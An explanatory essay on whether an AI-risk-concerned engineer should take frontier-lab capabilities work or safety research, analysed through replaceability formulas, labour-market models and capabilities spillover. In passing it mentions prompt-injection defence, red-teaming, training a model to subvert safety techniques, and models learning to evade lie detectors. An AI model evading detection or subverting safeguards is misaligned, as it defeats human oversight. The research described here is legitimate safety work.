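# Replaceability and capabilities spillover when choosing between frontier-lab engineering and AI safety research

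## The choice between lab engineering and safety research

Some software engineers believe that advanced AI could do severe harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it, and they want their work to lower that risk. They can build systems at a frontier lab (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models), do engineering for a safety team inside one, or do specialised safety research, often at a nonprofit. The choice is awkward because someone else might have done the same work anyway, and because the work might also make AI systems more capable. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, reviewed the question in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), drawing on three surveys of experts. Its recommendation was "it's complicated".

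Ruth is an invented engineer facing a realistic version of this choice. She has written software for eight years, the last four on machine-learning systems, and has co-written two research papers. She thinks there is a real chance that AI ends in catastrophe. She has offers to build training infrastructure at a frontier lab, to do safety engineering at the same lab, and to do safety research at a nonprofit.

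### What the three jobs involve

The infrastructure offer pays best. It closely matches Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), a vacancy the company updated in August 2026. RL is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces answers or actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that score well. Anthropic's researchers use it to finetune the company's Claude models, and Ruth would maintain the training systems they rely on. She might profile the training pipeline to see where it wastes time, work out why a run has slowed down partway through, adapt the code to a new model architecture, or write a fast and stable version of a researcher's newly proposed algorithm. Anthropic wants at least four years of software engineering experience and offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year.

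Other infrastructure teams have more demanding hours. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* role involves keeping the company's pretraining runs going. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The engineer debugs problems at every level, from the hardware and network to the model's behaviour during training, is on call during launches, and sometimes works evenings and weekends. Anthropic tells applicants that the institutional knowledge they build will compound "in ways that can't be easily transferred". If that is right, an engineer two years into the job is much harder to replace than one who has just received an offer.

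On the safety side of the lab, Ruth's work would look like the job in Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025). She would train classifiers to flag misuse and build the pipelines that generate data for them. She would write systems to catch harms that only show up across many conversations, such as a coordinated cyberattack or an influence operation. She would also defend AI agents against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and research ways to automate red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. The pay is $350,000 to $500,000, while the infrastructure range starts at $500,000. The skills for the two jobs overlap heavily. In the infrastructure job, Ruth would gain experience with reinforcement learning and large-scale machine-learning systems, and Anthropic counts both in a safeguards applicant's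 favour.

The nonprofit offer resembles the *Research Scientist* role at FAR.AI, a research institute founded in 2022 with offices in Berkeley and about forty staff. Ruth would take over and advance an existing line of safety research, propose new ones and publish her findings. Among other questions, the institute studies when a lie detector makes a model more honest and when it makes the model better at evading detection. It also studies how to break the safeguards on frontier models and how to strengthen them. Ruth would still write a lot of code, since FAR.AI's scientists help build implementations and run experiments, with engineers reviewing their code and pair programming with them. The institute looks for a PhD or several years of research experience, among other things, and its *Research Scientist* page lists a salary of $120,000 to $190,000.

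That is under a quarter of the infrastructure salary, before any equity from the lab. But nonprofit pay isn't always low. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, offers $286,000 to $503,000 in its *Member of Technical Staff* listing, close to the lab's safeguards range. Labs and nonprofits differ more consistently in access than in pay. 80,000 Hours points out that people inside a frontier company may have stronger models, more computing power and more information than safety researchers outside. FAR.AI narrows the gap somewhat by testing models for developers such as OpenAI before release.

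### Research engineers and research scientists

A research engineer mainly builds and runs the software, training systems and experiments that research needs, while a research scientist mainly chooses the questions, designs the studies and interprets the results. *AI safety researcher career review*, a piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes researchers as directing the programme and engineers as creating the systems and doing the analysis. Engineers therefore have less say over the goals, but the review still recommends that they care about safety because they will then prioritise better and carry their skills to other safety projects.

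80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* divides the field into research leads and contributors. A lead proposes projects, manages a team and sets direction, which takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Most leads have a PhD. A contributor carries out the research and, in experimental work, needs to be very good at programming. A strong software engineer could apply for contributor roles straight away, even without a background in machine learning. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably do more good in general, but that a person's fit for the role matters more than the type of role.

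Several employers no longer separate the titles of engineer and researcher. In *Join the team making AI safe*, an earlier version of its careers page, Anthropic said that large models had dissolved the boundary between engineering and research, and that all its technical hires shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". The later version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits the claim about the boundary but still says that every paper has engineers as authors, often as first author. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a single job under both names. The person hired might train a language model to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques, measure how well it succeeds, and help write the paper. METR has merged its engineer and scientist applications into a single post, and FAR.AI tells applicants for either role to expect significant overlap.

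Recruiting pages are written to make jobs attractive, so some of these claims should be discounted. Anthropic's own RL vacancy says the engineer will implement algorithms "proposed by a researcher", which is a fairly traditional division of labour. The earlier careers page also says that candidates tend to have mostly engineering or mostly research experience, and that the company adapts its interviews accordingly. Ruth would do better to ignore the title and ask each employer who picks the questions, because that affects how replaceable she is. If a lab hired someone else to work through the same list of tasks, roughly the same work would get done, faster or slower, but a nonprofit that hired someone else to set its research agenda might end up with a different one.

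### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, and safety work is that whose main aim is to reduce the risk of severe harm from them. Because a project's main effect can differ from its main aim, the same project can be both, and much of the argument over Ruth's choice comes from such projects.

Some jobs are easy to classify, such as keeping a pretraining run going (capabilities) or monitoring for coordinated cyberattacks (safety). 80,000 Hours counts the overwhelming majority of frontier-lab jobs as capabilities work, including sales and fundraising, because they all help the company build more powerful systems sooner. In the August 2024 revision of its review, it guessed that scaling up models with more computing power and data speeds progress most, and that fine-tuning and other work after pretraining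 speeds it less. That ranking is now dated, because a month later OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic now tells applicants for its reinforcement learning job that their work will directly enable "breakthroughs in AI capabilities and safety". Ruth should count the infrastructure offer as capabilities work, whatever else it supports.

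Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, is the usual example of a hard case. Many researchers regard it as a safety technique because it helps control what a model does. 80,000 Hours grants that it has also arguably sped up the whole field, since a model that does what people want is far more useful, and useful models attract users and investment. It guesses that a lot of safety research of this kind still reduces risk on balance, but adds that people disagree sharply about which research that is. Current vacancies show the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that studies how to make models understand what users are asking for, act on it faithfully and report their limitations honestly. The team publishes its results and also builds promising techniques into the models that OpenAI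 deploys. Honest reporting of limitations sounds like safety work, but the team also works on following instructions well, which customers pay for.

The same dispute applies to the nonprofit offer. Researchers disagree so much about what will work that, according to 80,000 Hours, some think certain safety strategies increase the risk of catastrophe. Ruth can't tell whether a job would help just from the team's name.

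### The two considerations, and why they interact

Replaceability is the degree to which a job's results would have come about anyway because someone else would have filled it. The EA Forum entry on the subject borrows an illustration from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs a hundred life-saving operations and seems to have saved a hundred lives, but if she had not taken the job another surgeon probably would have, so the difference she made is smaller. Ruth's equivalent is the runner-up, the candidate the employer would have hired had she declined. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened otherwise, and a strong runner-up shrinks it. (As AI systems write more of the labs' code, the stand-in for some of her work may not be a person at all.)

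The other consideration is that the work might speed up AI. If powerful systems arrive sooner, everyone has less time to learn how to make them safe. An engineer can speed up AI directly, by making training faster, or indirectly, by improving products that bring in money for the next models. This concern is strongest for the infrastructure offer, but it also applies to the safety offers, as RLHF shows. When work or skills meant for safety also advance capabilities, this is usually called capabilities spillover.

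Replaceability determines the size of every effect of Ruth's work, good or bad, including capabilities spillover. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the infrastructure job does ten units of harm over the years Ruth would hold it, the safeguards job does ten units of good, and the runner-up for either post would have nine-tenths of her effect. Then taking the infrastructure job adds one unit of harm, and taking the safeguards job adds one unit of good. If the runner-up would have only a fifth of her effect, Ruth adds eight units of harm or eight of good. If she is fully replaceable, a capabilities job does no extra harm and a safety job no extra good.

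So if Ruth discounts the harm of the infrastructure job because the lab would fill it without her, she must also discount what she would achieve on the safeguards team, since the lab has many applicants for both posts and would fill either one. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, counting the full harm of the infrastructure job but dismissing the good she could do at the nonprofit because many other people want that job.

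To be consistent, Ruth should ask the same question about each offer, though she may get different answers. 80,000 Hours reports that roles aimed at reducing risk can be very hard to fill, because they require skill, sometimes years of experience, and a thorough understanding of the risks. If the runner-up for the safeguards job is much weaker than Ruth, and the runner-up for the infrastructure job is nearly as good, she can say without contradiction that she would do little harm in the infrastructure job and a lot of good in the safeguards job. But she needs evidence about both pools of applicants to support that claim.

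Replaceability shrinks a job's effects, but it doesn't turn a harmful job into a helpful one unless the runner-up would do the work differently, for example by ignoring a danger that Ruth would have reported. Ruth also keeps the salary, which she could give away, and the skills she gains, however many other people could have taken the job. On many moral views she keeps the responsibility too. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes to be harmful, even if someone else would do it otherwise. The more replaceable Ruth is, the more her decision depends on considerations like these.

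People who have thought about choices like Ruth's tend toward one of three views. Some think one more engineer at a frontier lab changes very little, so she can take the infrastructure job for what she will learn and earn there. Others think someone who fears these systems should not help make them more powerful, even if another engineer would otherwise take the job. A third group thinks an extra person adds much more to a small safety team than to a large capabilities effort, so Ruth should join a safety team.

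## How to estimate what changes when one person takes a job

*Replaceability* (2012), a blog post, quantifies the surgeon example. If she performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, she saves about 4,000 people. But if she retired at 47, other surgeons would save the 2,000 people she would have saved after that. If she would save 4,400 people over her career and her replacement would save 4,000, she saves an extra 400 by becoming a surgeon. If she would save only 3,600, then 400 fewer people are saved than if her replacement had taken the job.

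In the simple analysis of replaceability, a person's impact in a job is their output minus what the runner-up would have produced. MacAskill (2013) used this analysis in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* to compare charity work with earning money to give away. In his hypothetical example, a graduate named Sophie could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charities have plenty of applicants, so someone slightly less efficient would otherwise do the job and save perhaps nine, which means Sophie saves one extra life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and donated most of her pay, nearly all of her donations would be extra, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated very little.

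MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity herself. He supposed that her donations would pay for two charity workers, that their charity would be ten times as cost-effective as hers, and that the runner-up for her charity job would have produced half the benefit anyway. Replacing that half with the nine-in-ten figure from Sophie's case would have raised his estimate fivefold, to 200.

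He reasoned the same way about a harmful job. If Sophie turned down a post as a petrochemical engineer, someone else would take it, so she probably wouldn't raise carbon emissions by accepting. He answered objections about harm and integrity separately. In a footnote he acknowledged that replacement can be considerably more complex, but he left out the complications because they didn't affect his philosophical point. Ruth has to consider them because she is choosing between actual offers.

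### The replacement chain

The simple analysis leaves out what the runner-up does after Ruth accepts the job. The runner-up takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else in turn. Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls this the Iteration Effect and proposes a "Sophisticated Analysis" that adds up the effect of every step. Todd also argues that consequences counted this way usually determine which career is ethically preferable, even after allowing for moral limits on what a person may do and for the bad example that someone in a harmful job might set.

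*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a chain of replacements. A software developer takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up, who is nearly as good, goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker. That weaker developer goes to Charity C and replaces someone who wasn't really qualified.

An invented example shows how much the later steps can matter. Suppose the three charities have one equally important post each, and four developers would do 10, 8, 7 and 5 units of work. If the best developer works in the field, the charities get 10 + 8 + 7 = 25 units, compared with 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 if she doesn't. She adds five units, but the simple analysis counts only the two at Charity A, which gets 10 instead of 8. The other three come from Charity B, which gets 8 instead of 7, and Charity C, which gets 7 instead of 5.

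Her contribution in this example equals her own output minus that of the weakest developer who would have found a post without her. *Impact above Replacement*, another EA Forum post, calls this the replacement view, after a baseball statistic that compares a player with the substitute the team would have called up. The post also describes three other ways to measure a person's impact. On the naive view, a person gets credit for everything she produces. The single comparison view is another name for the simple analysis. The God view compares what everyone does in the world where she takes the job with what everyone does in the world where she doesn't. This view is correct by definition, but nobody has the information to apply it.

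However, a computer simulation can calculate it for an invented world. *Impact above Replacement* describes a simulation with two fields, each with a pool of people who differ in talent and a set of jobs that multiply talent by different amounts. The most talented person gets the job with the highest multiplier, the next most talented gets the next job, and so on until the jobs run out. The program then picks one employed person at random from each field, treats the pair as one person's prospects in the two fields, and records which field would be the better choice under each view. It repeats this 10,000 times. The table shows the percentage of times Field A was the better choice under each view.

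| Field A | Field B | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | God |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 more talented people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 70 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 100 people, 10 jobs | 51 | 26 | 53 | 49 |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 200 people, 100 jobs | 68 | 56 | 56 | 57 |

The simple analysis goes badly wrong in the third row, where the fields differ only in size. The runner-up in a small pool tends to be further behind, so the simple analysis favors the small field about three times in four. The God view favors neither field by much, because the people further down the chain make up the difference. Safety research is a much smaller field than capabilities work, so the simple analysis may overstate the case for Ruth choosing it.

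The simulation assumes that employers always pick the best candidate, that vacancies fill at once, that people without a job in the field contribute nothing, and that a unit of effort is worth the same in both fields. Two methods could also each favour Field A in half the runs but disagree on every run, so matching totals don't guarantee matching choices. The replacement view also needs a reference group, because Ruth would get a different answer depending on whether the weakest person who could do her safety job is taken to be the weakest safety researcher or the weakest machine-learning engineer. The post gives only a 15% probability that people would have noticeably more impact if they adopted the replacement view.

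### A fuller formula

Ruth can't trace the whole chain, but she can estimate the first step properly. Let *v* be her output in the post, *r* the runner-up's output in the same post, *q* the chance that the post stays empty without her, *d* the runner-up's output elsewhere if she displaces them, and *a* her output in her best alternative.

If she takes the post, she produces *v* and the runner-up produces *d* somewhere else. If she declines, she produces *a* somewhere else. There is then a chance *q* that the employer hires nobody, in which case the runner-up still produces *d*. Otherwise the runner-up takes the post and produces *r* instead of *d*. Subtracting the second world from the first gives:

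**change = *v* − (1 − *q*)(*r* − *d*) − *a***

A safety post might have *v* = 10, *r* = 8, *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 3, ignoring *a* for now. The runner-up would add five more units in this post than elsewhere and would have an 80% chance of getting it, so Ruth adds 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 units. The simple analysis gives only two, because it leaves out 1.6 units for the chance that the post would have stayed empty and 2.4 for the runner-up's work elsewhere.

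A delay in hiring also counts towards *q*. If Ruth would stay for five years and the employer would need a year to find someone else, the post would be empty for a fifth of that time. *d* covers the rest of the chain, so it should be the runner-up's net effect after allowing for whoever they displace. Ruth could apply the same formula to the runner-up's next job and the one after that, but after a step or two she would be guessing.

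If the job is harmful, *v* and *r* are negative, say −10 and −8, with *q* still at 0.2. If the runner-up would join another lab and do three units of harm there, Ruth's acceptance changes the total by −6. If the runner-up would leave AI, *d* is zero and the change is −3.6. The simple analysis gives −2 in both cases. The harm is larger when the runner-up joins another lab because two engineers then advance capabilities where there might have been one. The excuse that someone else would do the job is therefore weakest where rejected engineers have many other labs to join.

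Ruth also has to work out *a* the same way as the rest. Suppose her best alternative to the harmful job is the safety post above. She would produce ten units there but add only six, so *a* is 6, and choosing the harmful job instead makes a difference of −6 − 6 = −12. To rank her offers, she can skip *a* and compare −6 with 6 directly.

### Comparing oneself with the marginal hire

Christiano (2013) tried to avoid most of these estimates in a set of rough notes. He considered someone who could either work on a project or earn money elsewhere and pay another person to do it. Her own work on the project is worth *V*, and her salary elsewhere would be *S*. The other person's work is worth *V′* and costs *S′*. She should earn the money only if *V′*/*S′* is greater than *V*/*S*, which means that the other person has a comparative advantage in the project.

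Ignoring tax, the lab would pay Ruth $600,000, while the nonprofit would pay $150,000 to her or anyone else it hired. If she took the lab job, lived on $150,000 and donated the rest, the nonprofit would have her $450,000 plus the salary it no longer paid her. It could hire four researchers, and her donation would do more good than her working there if each did more than a quarter of the good she would have done. Christiano asked why anyone as capable as the donor would accept so much less than they could earn. The four researchers might be much weaker than Ruth, or they might love the work enough to take the pay cut. He also thought that people who care about a project do better work on it in ways an employer can't monitor. He tentatively concluded that people in effective altruism, the movement around 80,000 Hours, undervalued direct work. His model leaves out the harm of the lab job, which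 Ruth would also have to subtract.

Under this approach, someone considering a job compares themselves with the marginal hire, who is the best candidate not yet working on the project or, in a large project, roughly the weakest person already on it. Christiano warned against judging the marginal hire by output alone. Someone two-thirds as productive can be worth much less than two-thirds as much, because they take up just as much of a manager's time. An employer might prefer to leave the post empty, which would raise *q*.

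### Counting jobs across a whole labour market

Another approach skips the individual runner-up and asks how many more people end up working in a field when one person joins it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* answers this with the textbook model of supply and demand. The result normally lies between zero and one, and it depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *D*, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks for the same fall. (Both are absolute values, and this *S* has nothing to do with Christiano's salary.)

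Suppose a field has *N* workers and one more joins. Wages drop by a tiny fraction, *p*. Employers respond by creating *D* × *N* × *p* jobs, and *S* × *N* × *p* existing workers leave for other fields. The newcomer's place has to come from one or the other, so the two amounts add up to one person, and *N* × *p* = 1/(*D* + *S*). The number of new jobs is therefore:

**increase in employment = *D*/(*D* + *S*)**

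If workers can easily move elsewhere, *S* is large. With *D* = 1 and *S* = 3, an extra worker adds only a quarter of a job, because other people leaving offsets the remaining three-quarters. 80,000 Hours thought that banking and consultancy probably fell below a half for this reason. If workers are attached to the field, they stay even when wages fall. With *D* = 1.5 and *S* = 0.5, an extra worker adds three-quarters of a job, and 80,000 Hours put charity work in the upper half of the range. If each engineer in a harmful field does ten units of harm, joining it adds 2.5 units in the first example and 7.5 in the second. Ruth should use this method instead of the earlier formula, because multiplying the two results would count the same displaced people twice.

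If a thousand extra applicants lead to 250 extra jobs, each one adds a quarter of a job in expectation, even though most employers won't react at all to one more applicant.

The elasticities are hard to find. 80,000 Hours cites one economist's estimate that the supply of nurses to a single hospital has an elasticity of 1.3 to 3.8, and a later study that put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, supply elasticities of 0.1 and 3.8 would give answers of about 0.9 and 0.2. Todd suggested a similar range, 0.2 to 0.8, in a comment on a blog post. In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), the speakers discussed a correction of about 0.5 as Todd's average guess, which Koehler said sounded suspiciously convenient.

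The model fails when wages can't change the number of jobs. In Britain, the number of training places for barristers is close to fixed, so one more applicant adds nobody to the profession. The same would hold for a lab team with a fixed headcount, at least until the next budget. At the other extreme, Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, that hired everyone who met their standard. When such a firm hires one more person, it doesn't turn anyone else away, so the number of people doing that work rises by close to one.

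A commenter called Paul replied to Kuhn that firms' hiring standards depend on how crowded the sector is. As it becomes more crowded, an extra hire is worth less, so firms raise the bar and eventually turn away someone they would once have taken. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that a fast-growing organisation may take years to reach the size it wants, and many people will have moved on before then. Kuhn's account might therefore be closer for the few years that Ruth would spend in a job, while Paul's would describe the sector over a decade.

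Even with a correct count of jobs, Ruth still has to estimate how much output changes. If a lab's researchers are already waiting for computing power, one more engineer running experiments may add much less than the average engineer does. But an engineer who makes training more efficient frees computing power for everyone else. Ruth would do this in the infrastructure job, so she can't assume that a shortage of chips would make her work there less harmful.

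### The retreat of July 2015

Before 2015, 80,000 Hours used replaceability to defend careers that many people thought unethical. In *The replaceability effect*, it considered someone who becomes an investment banker and gives away half of their income. It said the banker would still do some harm, but less than it first appeared, because plenty of other people wanted the job. It also mentioned the replacement chain but set it aside, arguing that banking was so competitive that the effects would be small. That doesn't follow, because in a very competitive field *q* is near zero and *r* is near *v*, so the fuller formula reduces to *d*, which is whatever the runner-up goes on to do. If the runner-up takes another banking job, the harm remains.

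In July 2015, Todd took back much of this in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the surgeon argument was good, but he often saw people misuse it in the two ways open to Ruth. Reasoning that someone else would take the job, some ignored the harm they might do in a field such as finance, and others dismissed the good they could do at a high-impact nonprofit. The surgeon argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and a large harm may still be large after it is halved.

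Todd gave three reasons why the true impact might stay large. The employer might be unable to find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate, who gets the offer, might be much better than the next one, since organisations often say hiring is very hard. And the runner-up is free to work for another organisation that does good. These reasons are why the formula includes *q*, a gap between *v* and *r*, and *d*, respectively.

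He added that most moral theories that don't judge acts by results alone forbid harming someone even if they would suffer the same harm anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him. Harmful work might also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

Todd then apologised, on behalf of himself and his colleagues, for how 80,000 Hours had handled replaceability. He wrote that in its early days it had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability". It had suggested that people could just compare themselves with whoever would have taken the job, and that their direct impact was typically near zero, and it had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. (This is hard to reconcile with his comment under Kuhn's post, where he wrote that 80,000 Hours had never told people their net direct impact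 in a harmful career was zero.) 80,000 Hours had also been slow to correct people once it knew they were misusing the idea. Todd feared that some of them had turned away from jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He had put off writing because he wanted to produce a full new analysis first, but he never made it a priority.

He still used the argument in favour of earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to donate more, because so few people donate 30% or more of their income. But he now called it a relatively weak reason for doing so. For most decisions he recommended either researching the particular job or concentrating on career capital, personal fit and how much good the organisation does. Considering personal fit partly accounts for replaceability, as he acknowledged, because someone who suits a job unusually well is probably better at it than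 the runner-up.

### What the runner-up cares about

In the formula, the runner-up matters only through *r* − *d*, the difference between what they would contribute in this post and elsewhere. What the runner-up cares about affects both numbers. Suppose the runner-up for Ruth's safety post shares her worries about AI. They would do the job well (*r* = 8) and would find other useful work if they didn't get it (*d* = 3). Now suppose the runner-up is a capable researcher who finds the topic interesting but doesn't care about the risk. Todd argued in the conversation with Koehler and colleagues that such people tend to pick less useful research topics, so say that *r* is 5. Say also that they would do nothing for safety elsewhere, which makes *d* 0. The difference is five units in both cases, so Ruth adds six either way.

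When applicants share the same aims, a strong runner-up is a weaker reason to withdraw than it seems. Even if the runner-up is as good as Ruth and certain to get the post if she withdraws, Ruth still adds *d* by taking it, because the field has one more person working in it. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* makes a similar point about machine-learning experts who are willing to work for a government or a small charity. Even if several good candidates apply for the same post, when one of these experts takes it, another candidate may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

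Koehler pointed out that if there are only a hundred useful posts and Ruth takes the last one, the runner-up has no useful post left to take and *d* shrinks towards zero. Todd agreed, but added that the runner-up could still earn money and donate some of it. The value of Ruth's safety offers therefore depends heavily on whether safety organisations have enough posts for the people they turn down.

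For the infrastructure job, a runner-up with different values would probably move to another lab, which gives the −6 worked out above. If the runner-up shared Ruth's worries and would move into safety work instead, *d* might be 3, and the change would be only −1.2. This seems unlikely, since most applicants for the job presumably want to build training systems.

Two people with different values would also act differently in the same job. 80,000 Hours argued that an ethically motivated banker would make better choices where the job allowed it, and would give away far more than the 0.4% of spending that high spenders gave on average. Ruth can count such differences in *v*, including the good her donations would do, but only if she would act on her values. If she expects to donate a tenth of her salary but not to speak up in meetings, *v* should include the good done by the donations but no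 benefit from speaking up.

She can get some of the missing numbers by asking employers. 80,000 Hours suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the applicant, which helps estimate *q*. Christiano preferred to ask what the marginal hire is like and whether they suit the job better than the applicant does, relative to their other options. He thought an employer could answer that more reliably than it could say how large a donation it would accept in place of the employee, because it knows its other candidates but can only guess what the applicant could earn elsewhere.

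## The view that one more engineer at a frontier lab changes little

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would still tell Ruth she could take the infrastructure job. Several of them appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects answers from 11 experts on whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities. The experts answered before 80,000 Hours first published its review of frontier-lab jobs in June 2023.

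Expert 8 argues that one more engineer changes little because the field is already large. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more person would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. Companies already have billions of dollars in incentives to do capabilities work, and a few extra people who care about the risk would hardly change the pace. Each of them might learn something that safety research later needs, or gain influence over how a lab behaves, and Expert 8 thinks these benefits would probably far outweigh the harm. The argument isn't meant for large labs or funders, whose decisions move many people at once.

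Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but thinks people in effective altruism dwell on it too much. A single engineer or researcher usually makes a small difference. The good she does by strengthening the organisation's safety research and influence, and by building her own career capital, could easily be larger.

Expert 1 wishes the labs would slow down, yet advises people early in their careers to take a technical job at one if it suits them better than their other options. At a junior level, what they learn probably does more good than their work does harm. Expert 1 makes an exception for jobs such as fundraising or creating hype about a lab's results, which can speed up the whole company and teach little that is useful for safety. The advice would also probably change if advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research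 by a month did good. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.)

### How far one person moves a field

Expert 8's fraction is easier to judge as a length of time. Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities work and progress is proportional to their number. After a year, one more person puts the field 1/10,000 of a year further ahead, or about 53 minutes. If 2,000 people work on safety, one more adds about 4.4 hours of that field's effort for each year worked.

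Those headcounts are only illustrative. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a LinkedIn count from 28 July 2026 of 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time technical safety workers in 2025 and another 500 in governance and policy. That count covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The page also cites a broader estimate by 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at major labs and in academia. The last row below uses 3,000 for that estimate.

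| Field | People | Time added per year worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, illustrative | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| All staff at three frontier labs, 2026 | 26,259 | 20 minutes |
| Safety, illustrative | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Technical safety, 2025 | 600 | 14.6 hours |
| Technical safety and governance, 2025 | 1,100 | 8 hours |
| Safety, broad estimate | 3,000 | 2.9 hours |

The lab total includes recruiters, salespeople and the labs' own safety teams, but leaves out Meta, xAI and every lab in China. If only 10,000 of the 26,259 people build AI systems, the answer goes back to 53 minutes. Job adverts don't show how many do because, as the research institute Epoch AI points out in its study of lab vacancies, a single "Research Engineer" listing might produce one hire, ten or none.

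Ruth also needs to judge how much harm an hour of capabilities progress does compared with the good an hour of safety progress does, because the two are different things and she can't just subtract one from the other. Expert 1's advice depends on this comparison.

The table treats Ruth as an average worker who displaces nobody. If each extra worker adds only about half a job, as Todd guessed, her 20 minutes at the lab fall to ten. Diminishing returns could reduce them further. If progress grows with the square root of the workforce, 1% more workers produce only about 0.5% more progress, which leaves five minutes.

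Differences in talent could raise the figure again. Expert 9, who opposes this view, says that top machine-learning researchers and engineers single-handedly contribute a large part of total progress. If Ruth were ten times as productive as the average employee, her 20 minutes would become more than three hours. Expert 11 says someone might have a stroke of genius that brings artificial general intelligence six months closer. A 1 in 13,000 chance of doing that in a given year would be worth, on average, 20 minutes of ordinary progress. Ruth is unlikely to be that person, but she would probably contribute more than the average employee because her job would be to make training faster for everyone.

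Whether losing 20 minutes is a small harm also depends on how much each lost minute raises the risk. Suppose that having one year less to prepare raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point (an invented figure), and that every minute counts equally. Losing 20 minutes then raises it by about 1 in 2.6 million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to about 3,000 expected deaths for each year Ruth works.

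Expert 8 would reply that shortening timelines today matters little for safety compared with having the right people in place when the critical period comes. That was easier to believe in 2023. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees wrote in a public statement that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, the critical period could fall within the years Ruth would spend in the job.

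80,000 Hours gives another reason to value the minutes less. If AI progress slows now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, progress may be faster and more dangerous later, when AI is much closer to being transformative. If so, some of the time Ruth takes away now would be regained later, when it is more useful.

### What she would take away from the job

Career capital is the most important benefit in Expert 1's argument. 80,000 Hours considers the frontier companies among the best places to learn about AI, and thinks working closely with the models makes their weaknesses easier to understand. It adds that these gains can matter more than direct impact early in a career, because junior employees have less effect and more years left to use what they learn.

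The first case is a new graduate who can't yet get a safety job. Three years at a lab would advance capabilities by about an hour. Suppose the experience made her 10% more productive over ten later years in safety. Using the count of 1,100 people in that field, she would add about eight hours of the whole field's effort. That is a good trade unless an hour of capabilities progress does more than eight times as much harm as an hour of the field's effort does good.

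Ruth already has two safety offers, so she would also give up three years of safety work. To make up for that alone, the lab job would have to make her 30% more productive over the following ten years. That figure is the same however many people work in the field. With eight years of experience and two papers, she probably has less to gain from the job than the graduate does. Most of the downside of her taking it is the lost safety work, which would remain even if she had no effect on capabilities.

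Ruth may not have ten years to use what she learns, either. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers think their skills will command a premium only briefly, because AI systems may take over more of the work of improving models. If Ruth had five useful years left and spent three of them on infrastructure, she would have to be two and a half times as productive in the last two to break even.

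Expert 1 suggests avoiding much of this downside by asking about a frontier lab's safety teams before assuming that the only choice is a pure capabilities job or nothing. Ruth's safeguards offer would give her many of the same colleagues and some of the same technical experience, and she could use the lab's models and computing power for safety straight away. She would lose that access when she left, so it is much less useful to someone who plans to build training systems first and do safety research elsewhere afterwards.

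### Influence from inside

Expert 8 thinks much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on colleagues and organisations, beyond the research itself. Other fields will have to adopt whatever safety researchers discover, so it helps to have people in those fields who already understand the risk. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, and says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus.

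Carlsmith describes one such decision in detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works at Anthropic on the constitution for Claude, which concerns the character and behaviour the company wants its model to have. He thought he was especially well suited to this job, and he wanted to see up close the companies he had long written about.

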